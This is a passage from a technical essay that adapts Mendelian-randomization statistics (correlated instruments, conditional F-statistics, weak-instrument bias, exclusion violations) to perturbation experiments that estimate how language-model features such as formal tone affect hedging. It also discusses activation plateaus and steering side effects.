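| Pruned at 0.1 | 20 | 27.7 | 0.091 (0.046) | −0.062 (0.18) | 0.062 (0.45) |
| Pruned at 0.4 | 75 | 1,224 | 0.057 (0.11) | −0.014 (0.55) | 0.110 (0.028) |
| Pruned at 0.6 | 151 | 17,762 | −0.038 (0.09) | −0.014 (0.41) | 0.040 (0.17) |
| Components | 30 | 24.9 | 0.075 (0.071) | −0.029 (0.29) | 0.000 (0.99) |

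Strict pruning implicates MCP-1 in stroke. Pruning at a threshold of 0.4 implicates eotaxin-1 instead. At 0.6, the evidence is again strongest for MCP-1, but MCP-1 now appears to protect against stroke. Batool and colleagues trust strict pruning and principal components, which have low condition numbers and give results that agree.

However, the component result is weak on its own. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.155 for MCP-1 and from about −0.12 to 0.12 for eotaxin-1, so eotaxin-1 could have an effect as large as the one estimated for MCP-1. The evidence is better for cardioembolic stroke, which is caused by clots from the heart. There, components gave an estimate of 0.254 for MCP-1 (p = 0.004), but strict pruning gave 0.270 (p = 0.005) and so would have led to the same conclusion here too. Components did add some precision, mostly for MCP-3, whose standard error for all stroke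 fell from 0.046 to 0.027.

The same instability appears with only one trait. Burgess and colleagues used 320 variants from one region to estimate the effect of testosterone on coronary artery disease:

| Method | Instruments | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional selection in a separate dataset | 8 | −0.258 | 0.097 |
| Conditional selection in the same dataset, p < 0.0001 | 6 | −0.009 | 0.058 |
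| Pruned at 0.2 | 8 | −0.110 | 0.094 |
| Pruned at 0.6 | 39 | −0.017 | 0.051 |
| Pruned at 0.8 | 62 | −0.137 | 0.031 |
| Pruned at 0.95 | 104 | −1.099 | 0.001 |
| Components, 99% of variance | 8 | −0.065 | 0.099 |
| Components, 99.9% of variance | 17 | −0.045 | 0.083 |

The estimate after pruning at a threshold of 0.95 is absurd, and a plot shows the fitted line missing most of the variants. At 0.9, the formula produced a negative variance. The result at 0.8 is more likely to mislead, because an estimate of −0.137 with a standard error of 0.031 looks like a solid finding. Conditional selection was also unreliable, since two reasonable ways of doing it gave opposite conclusions. Burgess and colleagues favor the principal components result and conclude that there is no strong evidence of an effect.

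They then repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time using a random subset of 180 variants. Across these repeats, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.028 with the 99% component rule, 0.044 with pruning at 0.2 and 0.402 with pruning at 0.8. They based their verdict that components are less precise but steadier on these results. But pruning at 0.4 was nearly as steady, with a standard deviation of 0.032 and a smaller average standard error (0.078 against 0.098 for components), so components are steadier mostly in comparison with pruning too little.

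### Rounded numbers and borrowed correlations

Loosely pruned analyses are sensitive to inconsistent inputs, and both groups measured how much inconsistency it takes to distort the results. In the simulation by Batool and colleagues, the weighted regression after pruning at 0.6 initially had a false positive rate of 9.1%. Taking the correlations from a separate sample of 10,000 people raised the rate to 11.2%, and using a separate sample of 1,000 raised it to 18.7%. Rounding the associations to three decimal places, as might be done for a published table, raised it to 15.1%. With principal components, the rate stayed between 7.1% and 7.2% under rounding and with the separate sample of 10,000.

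Burgess and colleagues also ran the opposite check, with consistent inputs. They drew the associations for the 320 variants directly from the distribution that the formula assumes, using the same correlation matrix in the simulation and the analysis, and then rounded the results. Power here is the chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

| Method | Power, unrounded | False positives, unrounded | False positives, two decimals |
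|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned at 0.2 | 24.8% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Pruned at 0.4 | 33.6% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Pruned at 0.6 | 54.3% | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| Pruned at 0.8 | 88.8% | 10.5% | 62.2% |
| Components, 99% of variance | 19.6% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Components, 99.9% of variance | 26.1% | 4.6% | 9.0% |

Without rounding, pruning at 0.6 had exactly the correct false-positive rate and at least twice the power of either component rule, so components don't extract more information from the variants. They perform better in practice because messy data make strict pruning necessary, but moderate pruning is better when the data are clean. Rounding also affects components, as the last column shows.

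### Correlated instruments without either remedy

Khan and colleagues are less concerned about correlation than either of these groups. They simulated two exposures with two instruments, and the estimates stayed unbiased even when the instruments had a correlation of 0.95. They report that the variance of the estimates hardly changed for correlations between 0.1 and 0.7, and was only twice as large at 0.9 as at 0.1. An earlier version of the paper, which simulated much stronger instruments, also reports this doubling.

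That figure looks too low for a variance. If both instruments raise both exposures, as they did here, the standard large-sample formula says that the variance grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the instruments. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies this by 5.2, which multiplies the standard error by 2.3. "Twice as large" therefore fits the spread of the estimates better than their variance. An experimenter deciding how many runs to make should plan for at least a fivefold increase.

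Even so, a fivefold increase in variance is a long way from reversed signs and 75% false positives. Much of the difference comes from the number of instruments. With two instruments and two exposures there are two equations in two unknowns, and the summary-data formula reduces to solving them:

$$\hat\theta = \hat\beta_X^{-1}\hat\beta_Y.$$

When there are as many instruments as exposures, the correlation matrix drops out of the estimate, so errors in it have no effect. With many more instruments than exposures, the equations are slightly inconsistent, and the inverse of the correlation matrix determines the weight of each. In the simulation by Batool and colleagues, most correlations were below 0.6, so pruning at 0.8 would have removed few of the 100 variants, leaving dozens more equations than were needed to estimate three effects.

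The other reason is where the data come from. When Khan and colleagues simulated genes and disease in the same people, with three to seven variants for three genes, a moderately wrong correlation matrix caused no noticeable bias. When they simulated two separate groups, every estimator they compared was biased with small samples, even when the analysis used the correct matrix for the disease study. The bias persisted until the gene-expression study had about 4,000 people and the disease study had about 140,000. Batool and colleagues used separate groups throughout.

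Khan and colleagues also tried a simpler method than pruning or principal components. They kept all the instruments and fit the associations by ordinary least squares, ignoring the correlations, which avoids inverting the correlation matrix. In theory this should be less precise than two-stage least squares, but they saw no difference in thousands of simulations. The simulations used only a handful of instruments, so it is hard to know whether the result would hold for hundreds.

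Another common fix is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, which makes the matrix easier to invert. When Burgess and colleagues added 0.1 in the testosterone data after pruning at 0.8, the estimate changed from −0.137 to −0.065. They recommend stricter pruning instead. Khan and colleagues found such a constant in the code of a published method. The method was still biased at every sample size they tried.

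They also criticize component methods. In their two-instrument simulation, a component method from the software package that Patel and colleagues describe reported only one usable dimension once the correlation reached 0.5, although the data could still determine both effects. This is puzzling because two equally weighted instruments with a correlation of 0.5 have a second component that carries 25% of the variance, which neither a 99% nor a 99.9% rule would discard. The problem may lie elsewhere in that implementation, but the result is still a good reason to check how many components the software has kept.

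They defend using correlated variants mainly on the grounds that there is often no alternative. They looked at 12 regions of the genome that are linked to coronary artery disease and affect several genes. Only two had at least as many nearly independent variants as genes. In one region, testing five genes separately in arterial tissue gave each an apparent effect of between 0.15 and 0.31. Testing them together, with 12 correlated variants, gave 0.19 for *PHACTR1* and less than 0.1 for the other four. In another region, laboratory work had already pointed to *ADAMTS7*. The joint analysis supported this, with an effect in the aorta of 0.18 for *ADAMTS7* and 0.025 for its neighbour *CTSH*. A second dataset gave 0.18 and 0.009.

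The approach stopped working when each combination of gene and tissue counted as a separate exposure. Most regions seemed to have fewer causal variants than exposures, so no way of handling the correlations could have helped.

### What later studies do

Later applied studies have not settled on one method. *Cis*-Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants from a single region, is popular for predicting drug effects because the region can be the gene that a drug targets. *Human genetics suggests differing causal pathways from HMGCR inhibition* studies the gene targeted by statins and uses components because pruning can be inefficient. It also sensibly limits the joint analysis to pairs of risk factors whose genetic associations were demonstrably not proportional to each other. *Molecular Basis of Synergistic Causal Effect of Dual GLP-1R and GIPR Agonists*, on the targets of a class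 of diabetes drugs, also uses components and warns that pruning can leave fewer instruments than exposures.

*Genetic analysis of circulating metabolic traits in 619,372 individuals* pruned variants to a squared correlation below 0.01, a stricter threshold than earlier studies used. In a sample this large, even variants with a weak residual correlation with a causal variant pass the test for inclusion. *Genome-wide association study for circulating metabolic traits in 619,372 individuals*, which describes the same analysis, adds a component method to check the pruned results.

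Researchers made these choices during other work, so they don't show which method is more accurate. In *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization*, Zhou, Karhunen and colleagues (2026) study variant selection directly, aiming to maximize explained variance. That is a natural goal for a single trait, but for several traits it has the same weakness as ranking components by strength.

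### What carries over to a model

An experimenter perturbing a network can avoid most of the conditions that favored principal components. The experimenter draws the perturbations and can record every one, so there is no need to borrow correlations from a reference population. Correlations computed from the recorded draws are better to use than those specified in the design, because the measured associations reflect the actual draws. If the design specifies a correlation of 0.9, the correlation across 1,000 draws will typically differ from it by about 0.006.

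The experimenter can also usually keep all the data in one sample, because recording the features on the graded runs takes little work, even when people have to grade the replies.

Rounding can still make the recorded perturbation differ from the one the network received. Many models run in a 16-bit number format in which values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to an activation entry of 10 has no effect. Running the perturbed layer and everything after it in 32-bit arithmetic largely fixes this.

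When the inputs are clean, the closest genetic precedent is the unrounded simulation by Burgess and colleagues, in which pruning at 0.6 had at least twice the power of components. The case for components is weaker still when model runs take little compute. In the simulation by Batool and colleagues, estimates had a standard deviation of 0.164 after pruning at 0.4, compared with 0.130 for components. Pruning would need about 60% more data to match that precision. Collecting that much extra data is expensive for a geneticist, but often easy for someone who can run the model again. If there are only modestly more perturbations than features, pruning may be unnecessary.

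More runs also make weak and redundant perturbations statistically significant, as happened with genetic variants in the study of 619,372 people. In a network, this should do little harm if the analysis uses the recorded correlations. Principal components may still be useful when there are thousands of perturbation components, there are few runs, and the experimenter has to estimate how the features respond.

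The genetic results are much less informative about nearly collinear features. Each simulated trait had five causal variants of its own. In the stroke study, the correlations between the three proteins' genetic associations were only 0.21, 0.27 and 0.01. For formal tone and legal subject matter with a cosine of 0.9, the corresponding correlation would be 0.9 if the perturbations were independent and had equal variance.

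## Whether the perturbations are strong enough to tell features apart

Perturbations can change both formal tone and legal subject matter a lot and still give little evidence about which one affects hedging. Telling them apart depends on how much the perturbations change one feature while the other stays fixed, and on whether the network responds roughly linearly to changes of that size.

### Strong for each feature, weak for the difference

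For a single trait, geneticists measure instrument strength with the *F-statistic*, which compares the variation the instruments explain with what chance alone would produce. Patel and colleagues describe it as roughly the share of variance explained, times the sample size, divided by the number of instruments. In Batool and colleagues' simulation, the five causal variants for each trait explained about 3.5% of its variance among 20,000 people, which gives an F-statistic of about 145.

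With several traits, every F-statistic can be large even when the traits respond in exactly fixed proportion, so that no analysis could separate their effects. Sanderson and Windmeijer (2016), in *A weak instrument F-test in linear IV models with multiple endogenous variables*, define a *conditional F-statistic* for this situation. For formal tone, given legal subject matter, the calculation is:

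1. Regress the legal reading on the components of the perturbation and keep the fitted values.
2. Regress the formal reading on those fitted values. The slope $\tilde\delta$ is how far formal tone moves, on average, when the perturbations raise legal subject matter by 1.
3. Subtract $\tilde\delta$ times the legal reading from the formal reading.
4. Regress what is left on the perturbation and compute its F-statistic, dividing by $k-1$ instead of the number of components $k$.

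In symbols,

$$F_{F\mid L} = \frac{(\hat\pi_F-\tilde\delta\,\hat\pi_L)^\top Z^\top Z\,(\hat\pi_F-\tilde\delta\,\hat\pi_L)}{(k-1)\left(\hat\sigma_F^2-2\tilde\delta\,\hat\sigma_{FL}+\tilde\delta^2\hat\sigma_L^2\right)},$$

where $\hat\pi_F$ and $\hat\pi_L$ hold the components' estimated effects on the two readings, $Z$ holds the recorded perturbations, and the $\hat\sigma$ terms are the variances and covariance of the noise in the readings. The numerator is large only if the perturbations move formal tone in ways that their effect on legal subject matter does not predict.

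In one of Sanderson and Windmeijer's simulations, with four instruments and 10,000 observations, the ordinary F-statistics averaged 1,290 and 2,503, while both conditional F-statistics averaged 4.7. An older version of the conditional statistic, which counts the noise in only one of the two exposures, gave 12 and 23 on the same data, so a researcher using it would often have judged these instruments strong.

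For the three traits that Batool and colleagues simulated, the ordinary F-statistic was 145 and the conditional one was about 22. Part of the drop occurs because the ordinary statistic divides by five variants and the conditional one by about fifteen. Dividing the same explained variance by fifteen gives about 48, so overlap between the traits accounts for the rest of the drop.

Instruments are much worse at separating closely related traits. Sanderson, Spiller and Bowden (2021), in *Testing and correcting for weak and pleiotropic instruments*, analysed 13 blood-fat measurements as possible causes of an eye disease. The ordinary F-statistics were between 8 and 12, but every conditional F-statistic was below 0.7. The concentration of very small lipoprotein particles appeared to raise the risk, with an estimate of 4.87 and a p-value of 0.005. When they kept only one measurement from each of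 four groups, the conditional F-statistics rose to between 4 and 8, and that estimate changed to −0.78, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Even when two features are nearly collinear, the effect of a third can be estimated accurately. Sanderson and Windmeijer simulated three exposures, two of which responded to the instruments in nearly the same proportions. The conditional F-statistic was 4.8 for each of those two and 198 for the third, whose estimated effect averaged 0.699 against a true effect of 0.7. An experimenter should therefore compute the conditional F-statistic for every feature.

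Many analysts consider instruments weak when the F-statistic is below 10. According to *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, this threshold comes from a calculation for one exposure. At an expected F-statistic of 10, the bias is at most about 10% of the bias in the ordinary observational association. According to the same review, the F-statistic varies a lot between datasets generated in the same way. Patel and colleagues call the threshold "mythical" but still a reasonable yardstick, and they warn against using the F-statistic to choose an analysis of the same data. An experimenter can follow that advice by measuring strength in a pilot and then drawing new perturbations.

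The usual critical values also assume that noise is equally large in every run and independent between runs. But the amount of noise in an SAE feature can vary by prompt, and repeated draws on one prompt share errors. Lewis and Mertens (2025), in *A Robust Test for Weak Instruments for 2SLS with Multiple Endogenous Regressors*, developed a test that allows for unequal and correlated noise.

For linear readings of the perturbed activation in paired runs, the change in each reading is exactly $Wz$, so the first stage has no noise and the conditional F-statistic is infinite unless the features are perfectly collinear. The statistic becomes useful when the experimenter has to estimate the responses, as with SAE features or features in a later layer.

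### Why the bias can go either way

With one exposure, weak instruments bias the estimate in a predictable direction. If the exposure and the outcome come from the same sample, the first stage partly fits noise that carries some of the confounding, so the estimate moves towards the observational association. If they come from separate samples, the first-stage noise is unrelated to the outcome and only pulls the estimate towards zero.

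With two features, noise in the estimated responses can also make one feature's effect look like the other's. Suppose an experimenter estimates how each of many independent perturbation components affects formal tone and legal subject matter in one set of runs, and hedging in another. The two features' true responses have a cosine of 0.9. Errors in the estimated responses add 10% to each feature's average squared response and are independent between features. The ordinary F-statistic is then 11 for each feature, but the conditional F-statistic is only about 2.

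Let formal tone raise hedging by 0.4 per unit and legal subject matter have no effect. If each component has equal weight, the regression on summary data converges on

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.40\\ 0.36\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.29\\ 0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of the two effects is estimated at 0.38 instead of 0.4, which is only 5% too low. The difference is estimated at 0.2 instead of 0.4, because the two responses differ so little that the noise is as large as the signal. Legal subject matter is assigned a spurious effect of 0.09, which would look statistically convincing with enough data on hedging. This bias would shrink with more runs to measure the features, but not with more runs to measure hedging.

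Noise in the responses can create an apparent effect, and it can also reverse or exaggerate a real one. If legal subject matter actually lowers hedging by 0.05 per unit, the same calculation gives an increase of about 0.05. If it actually raises hedging by 0.10, the calculation gives an increase of 0.16.

The direction of the bias can also depend on whether the estimates use one sample or two. In a simulation from the same 2021 paper, Sanderson and colleagues used two exposures with effects of 0.5 and −0.3, and instruments with conditional F-statistics just under 10. Single-sample estimates averaged 0.548 and −0.333, further from zero than the true effects. Two-sample estimates averaged 0.469 and −0.276, closer to zero.

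When two features respond in nearly fixed proportion, the errors in their estimated effects tend to offset each other. If formal tone moves by about $\delta$ for each unit of legal subject matter, the data determine the combination $\delta\theta_F+\theta_L$ well but each effect poorly. Sanderson and Windmeijer prove that, in large samples with nearly proportional responses, the bias in $\theta_L$ is $-\delta$ times the bias in $\theta_F$. In their simulation, $\delta$ was 0.7 and the true values of $\theta_F$ and $\theta_L$ were 0.5 and −0.3. The estimates averaged 0.524 and −0.317, which give the same combination as the true values, 0.05.

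*Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024) points out that a low conditional F-statistic is not in itself a reason to abandon the analysis. LIML and similar estimators allow for errors in the responses, but they need the correlation between the errors for different features. The two-sample form of the conditional F-statistic needs it too. When Sanderson and colleagues set that correlation to zero in their simulation, the statistic fell from about 9 to 0.45. An experimenter who records all the features in the same runs can estimate the correlation directly.

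### How far a random push moves a feature

Removing the noise from the first stage removes the bias, but the experimenter still has to measure the behaviour precisely enough to tell the features apart. This is hard in a large activation because a random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with any given feature. An activation in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 has 2,304 numbers, so the typical cosine is 1/48, or about 0.02, and a random perturbation of length 10 typically changes a feature's reading by about 0.21. If legal subject matter has a cosine of 0.9 with formal tone, the part of its change that is independent of formal tone is only about 0.09.

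To see how this affects precision, let perturbations change each reading with variance $\tau^2$, let the two changes have correlation $\rho$, and let the unexplained variation in the behaviour have variance $s^2$. The usual formula for a regression with $N$ runs gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\begin{pmatrix}\hat\theta_F\\ \hat\theta_L\end{pmatrix} = \frac{s^2}{N\tau^2(1-\rho^2)}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\rho\\ -\rho & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

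The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_F-\hat\theta_L) = \frac{2s^2(1+\rho)}{N\tau^2(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{2s^2}{N\tau^2(1-\rho)}.$$

As the responses become proportional, $\rho$ approaches 1 and this variance grows without limit. It is 10 times its uncorrelated value at $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 times at $\rho = 0.99$. The variance of the *sum* of the effects has $1+\rho$ in the denominator instead, so it falls slightly.

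Suppose hedging scores vary between sampled replies with a standard deviation of 1, and the experimenter wants a standard error of 0.1 for the effect of formal tone. If the two reading directions have a cosine of 0.9, random perturbations of length 10 require about 12,000 runs. Perturbations of the same typical length that stay in the plane of those two directions require about 11 runs.

Random noise in all directions also moves everything that affects hedging from outside the plane, and this extra variation grows in proportion to the dose. A larger dose therefore helps against random variation in the replies but not against this extra variation.

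### A bound for softer interventions

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, which is mainly about unstable feature rankings, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that correlated features can be even harder to separate. They consider *soft interventions*, which set one feature but leave the other correlated with it. They argue that telling the two features' effects apart takes on the order of $1/(1-\rho)^2$ samples. At a correlation of 0.99, that is a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 in the variance formula above.

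The argument is short. Let one feature have an effect of $\beta+\delta$ and the other $\beta-\delta$, and suppose the experimenter wants to know which is which. The experimenter sets formal tone to $x$, and legal subject matter follows at an average of $\rho x$. Hedging then rises per unit of $x$ by

$$(\beta+\delta)+\rho(\beta-\delta) \quad\text{or}\quad (\beta-\delta)+\rho(\beta+\delta),$$

depending on whether formal tone has the larger or the smaller effect. These slopes differ by $2\delta(1-\rho)$. The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so

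$$n \ge \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\eta)^2\,\sigma^2}{4\delta^2(1-\rho)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the $z$ terms depend on the error rates that the experimenter will accept.

The algebra is correct, but the experimenter it describes does less than a network allows. The experimenter pushes only one feature and compares hedging only with the value set for that feature, ignoring the recorded value of the other. In this setup, legal subject matter varies around $\rho x$, and a regression on both readings can use that variation. Caraker and colleagues derive the milder factor of $1/(1-\rho)$ for the contrast in such a regression. The test also assumes that $\beta$ and $\delta$ are known. Otherwise, a single slope gives one equation for two unknown effects, and no number of samples can separate them.

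Suppose one feature has an effect of 0.4 and the other has none, but we don't know which is which. The table shows how many runs are needed to tell them apart when each reading typically moves by 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

| Correlation | One feature set, the other ignored | One feature set, both recorded | Features pushed in opposite directions |
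|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 | 39 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 3,864 | 193 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 386,000 | 1,930 | 10 |

The bound is therefore not a limit when the experimenter can aim the perturbations at the contrast. Caraker and colleagues similarly point out that when interventions break the correlation completely, the required number no longer depends on $\rho$.

Aiming a perturbation to separate two features takes a longer perturbation when their reading directions are nearly parallel. If the directions have a cosine of $\rho = 0.99$, a perturbation of length 1 can raise both readings by 1, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes a length of 14. If the length is held fixed, the number of perturbations needed to tell the features apart grows as $1/(1-\rho)$, as it does without aiming. How much an experimenter gains by aiming therefore depends on how long a perturbation can be before the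 network responds differently.

### Activation plateaus

Networks often damp small perturbations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturbed activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, using 30 short snippets of web text. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had very little effect. Researchers call the range of rotations with little effect an *activation plateau*.

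Earlier experiments on GPT-2 indicate how wide the plateau is. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, activations had a typical length of about 56. The late-layer response rose most steeply after a push of about 21 towards another real activation, or 26 towards a random point with matching statistics. Both pushes are more than a third of the typical activation length. The plateaus were also flatter around real activations than around artificial ones, so a study that uses perturbations as instruments may start where damping is strongest.

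Lee and Heimersheim also saw a plateau in GPT-2's next-word predictions, but that is weaker evidence of damping. They measured the change with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It grows with the square of a small change, so its curve starts flat even in a linear network. In such a network, the distance between two late-layer activations would grow in proportion to the perturbation, so a flat start there is stronger evidence of damping.

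Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define the *plateau-breaking angle* as the smallest rotation at which the late-layer response exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold, for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. They then tested mixtures of the two directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the breaking angles for the pure directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture, where $\varphi$ sets the proportions. They fitted

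$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1.$$

The exponent $p$ shows how mixtures compare with pure directions. If $p=2$, only the overall size of the push matters, once each direction has been scaled by its own sensitivity. If $p$ is larger, a mixture must be longer than a pure push to break the plateau. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be longer by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$.

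| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference between matched prompts) | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised to change later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Principal components of activations | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers interpret it as *feature-specific error correction*. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must suppress interference between them while letting real features through, so it should respond more to a feature's own direction than to a mixture. They acknowledge other explanations, such as later layers pushing unusual activations back towards normal ones.

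The effect is small at these values. With $p=2.3$, an even mixture must be about 5% longer than a pure push. The exponent for the model's true features may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate them. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

The experiment also left out the pairs that matter most for separating correlated features. The method makes each pair of directions perpendicular before mixing them, which would badly distort overlapping directions, so the researchers kept only the 318 of 528 pairs with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. The results therefore don't show how a network responds to a contrast between two features with a cosine of 0.9.

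### What damping does to the estimates

As an exaggerated example, suppose later layers respond only to the part of a change in a feature's reading that exceeds 1. A random perturbation of length 10 in 2,304 dimensions typically changes the reading by 0.21, so almost no run moves the later feature. A perturbation of the same length along the reading direction changes the reading by 10 and moves the later feature by 9.

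Effects also no longer add. A push of 0.8 has no effect, but two such pushes together have an effect of 0.6. For two features at right angles, a push of 1.4 along either one moves that feature by 0.4 in later layers. An even mixture of the same length changes each feature's reading by only 0.99, so neither feature moves in later layers. This example corresponds to an infinite $p$, far above the measured values, but any $p$ above 2 rules out an exactly linear response.

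The estimated effect then depends on the dose. Let hedging rise by 0.4 for each unit that gets past the threshold. With Gaussian perturbations, the regression slope equals the average gradient, which here is 0.4 times the share of perturbations that exceed the threshold:

| Standard deviation of the reading | Share above the threshold | Estimated effect on hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.02 |
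| 1 | 32% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.25 |

Measuring the feature *after* the damping would fix the estimate in this example. At the smallest dose, the perturbation moves the later feature by only 5% of the original push, but it also moves hedging by only 5% of the undamped amount, so the ratio of the two changes is 0.4 at every dose. However, the first stage is much weaker, which lowers the conditional F-statistic and brings back the risk of bias. Measuring later also leaves more ways for the perturbation to bypass the feature.

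A small perturbation may not change an SAE feature at all on prompts where ReLU holds it at zero. If a feature is active on 5% of prompts and small perturbations never activate it on the rest, its average response is a twentieth of its response on the active prompts. A regression that uses the average response would need 400 times as many runs for the same precision. The experimenter can avoid this by using only prompts on which the feature was active before the perturbation, but the estimate then describes only those prompts.

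### Checking several doses

An experimenter can look for these problems by repeating the study with the same distribution of directions at several sizes, such as half, one and two times the planned dose. If the response is linear, the estimates should agree within their errors. With independent runs at each dose, the test for one feature's effect is

$$Q=\sum_c\frac{(\hat\theta_c-\bar\theta)^2}{\operatorname{se}_c^2},$$

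where $\hat\theta_c$ is the estimate at dose $c$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average of the estimates, weighted by their precision. With three doses, a linear response gives a $Q$ above 6 only about 5% of the time.

If the table's estimates of 0.02, 0.13 and 0.25 have standard errors of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, $Q$ is 13.5. A value at least that large would occur in about one in 800 studies if the response were linear. The errors halve as the dose doubles because the noise in the replies stays the same. If the experimenter reuses the same prompts at every dose, the errors are correlated and the test must allow for that, for example by resampling whole prompts.

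The smallest dose is the most likely to stay in the linear range but gives the least precise estimate. With standard errors four times as large, the same three estimates would give a $Q$ below 1 and appear to agree. Agreement is informative only when the errors are small enough for an important difference to show. Estimates from doses that all lie on the plateau can also agree but fail to predict the effect of a larger dose.

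Squared terms do not show up in the slope when $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, so the experimenter should also compare the effects of $z$ and $-z$. To test whether effects add, the experimenter can run the same prompt with $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1+z_2$, and check whether the change from $z_1+z_2$ equals the sum of the other two.

When the estimates differ by dose, no single effect per unit describes the network, but the experimenter can report the effect at each dose. In the damped example, the correct average is 0.02 for small pushes and 0.25 for large ones.

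## When a perturbation reaches behaviour by another route

A perturbation strong enough to separate formal tone from legal subject matter can still change the model's hedging without acting through either feature. That would violate the exclusion assumption, which can fail even when the perturbation is drawn at random.

### The size of the bias

The derivation of the estimator assumed that the gradient of the behaviour is a weighted sum of the reading directions, $g = W^\top\theta$. Now let $r$ be the part of the gradient that comes from every other route:

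$$g = W^\top\theta + r.$$

Substituting this into the estimator gives

$$\hat\theta = (WCW^\top)^{-1}WCg = \theta + (WCW^\top)^{-1}WC\,r.$$

The last term is the bias. It depends on the reading directions, the distribution of the perturbations and the bypassing effect, but not on the number of runs.

For example, suppose the model also hedges more when the user stands to lose a lot from a wrong answer. Randomizing removes the stakes in the *prompt* as a confounder. But the perturbation may itself raise the model's internal reading of the stakes, and the experimenter hasn't measured that reading. Let the activation have three numbers, and let the reading directions be

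$$w_F = (1, 0, 0), \quad w_L = (0.9, 0.436, 0), \quad w_S = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$$

for formal tone, legal subject matter and stakes. Formal tone has an effect of 1 on hedging, legal subject matter has none, and stakes have an effect of 0.5. Then $r = 0.5\,w_S = (0, 0.3, 0.4)$. With isotropic noise,

$$Wr = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.131\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\theta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\-0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.131\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.38\\0.69\end{pmatrix}.$$

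Legal subject matter now appears to matter almost twice as much as formal tone. Raising the second number in the activation raises hedging by 0.3, and the regression can fit this only by giving legal subject matter an effect of 0.69. Raising the first number also raises legal subject matter, by 0.9, so the regression attributes 0.62 of the resulting increase in hedging to legal subject matter and leaves 0.38 for formal tone. The estimate for formal tone is therefore wrong even though its reading direction is at right angles to that of stakes.

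More generally, suppose an unlisted feature has an effect of $e$ and its reading direction has cosines $c_F$ and $c_L$ with the two listed ones, which have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other. Then

$$\text{error in } \hat\theta_F+\hat\theta_L = \frac{e\,(c_F+c_L)}{1+\rho}, \qquad \text{error in } \hat\theta_F-\hat\theta_L = \frac{e\,(c_F-c_L)}{1-\rho}.$$

In the example, the sum is nearly right, at 1.07 instead of 1, but the difference is −0.31 instead of 1. Collinearity magnifies exactly the error that matters for telling the features apart. Keeping the overlaps with stakes at 0 and 0.26 and changing only $\rho$ gives:

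| Cosine between formal and legal | Formal tone (true effect 1) | Legal subject matter (true effect 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | −0.27 | 1.34 |

More runs make the wrong answer look more certain. If each component of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the rest of the variation in paired runs has a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for formal tone is about 0.36 to 0.40 with 10,000 pairs. With a million pairs, the interval would be a tenth as wide, around the same value.

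Substituting perturbations aimed at the contrast between the two features into the formula gives the same bias as isotropic noise, with a smaller standard error. Measuring the stakes as well, by adding $w_S$ as a third row of $W$, removes the bias and gives the correct estimates of 1, 0 and 0.5.

### Unlisted features in steering experiments

Steering experiments give some idea of how far an edit to one feature spreads. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) took 300 SAE features in each of four models and added each feature's writing direction to the activation at the last position of many text snippets. Duan measured stability, the average absolute cosine between an edit's effect on the logits in one snippet and its average effect over all of them. A stability of 1 would mean that the effect always lay along the same line. Duan also measured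 collateral spread, the number of features in a later layer's SAE that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

In GPT-2 small, stability was between 0.5 and 0.6 in the feature groups Duan tested on fresh text. In Llama 3.1 8B it was only about 0.2, so the same edit had largely different effects from one snippet to the next. Each edit in Llama moved roughly three of the later features Duan tracked.

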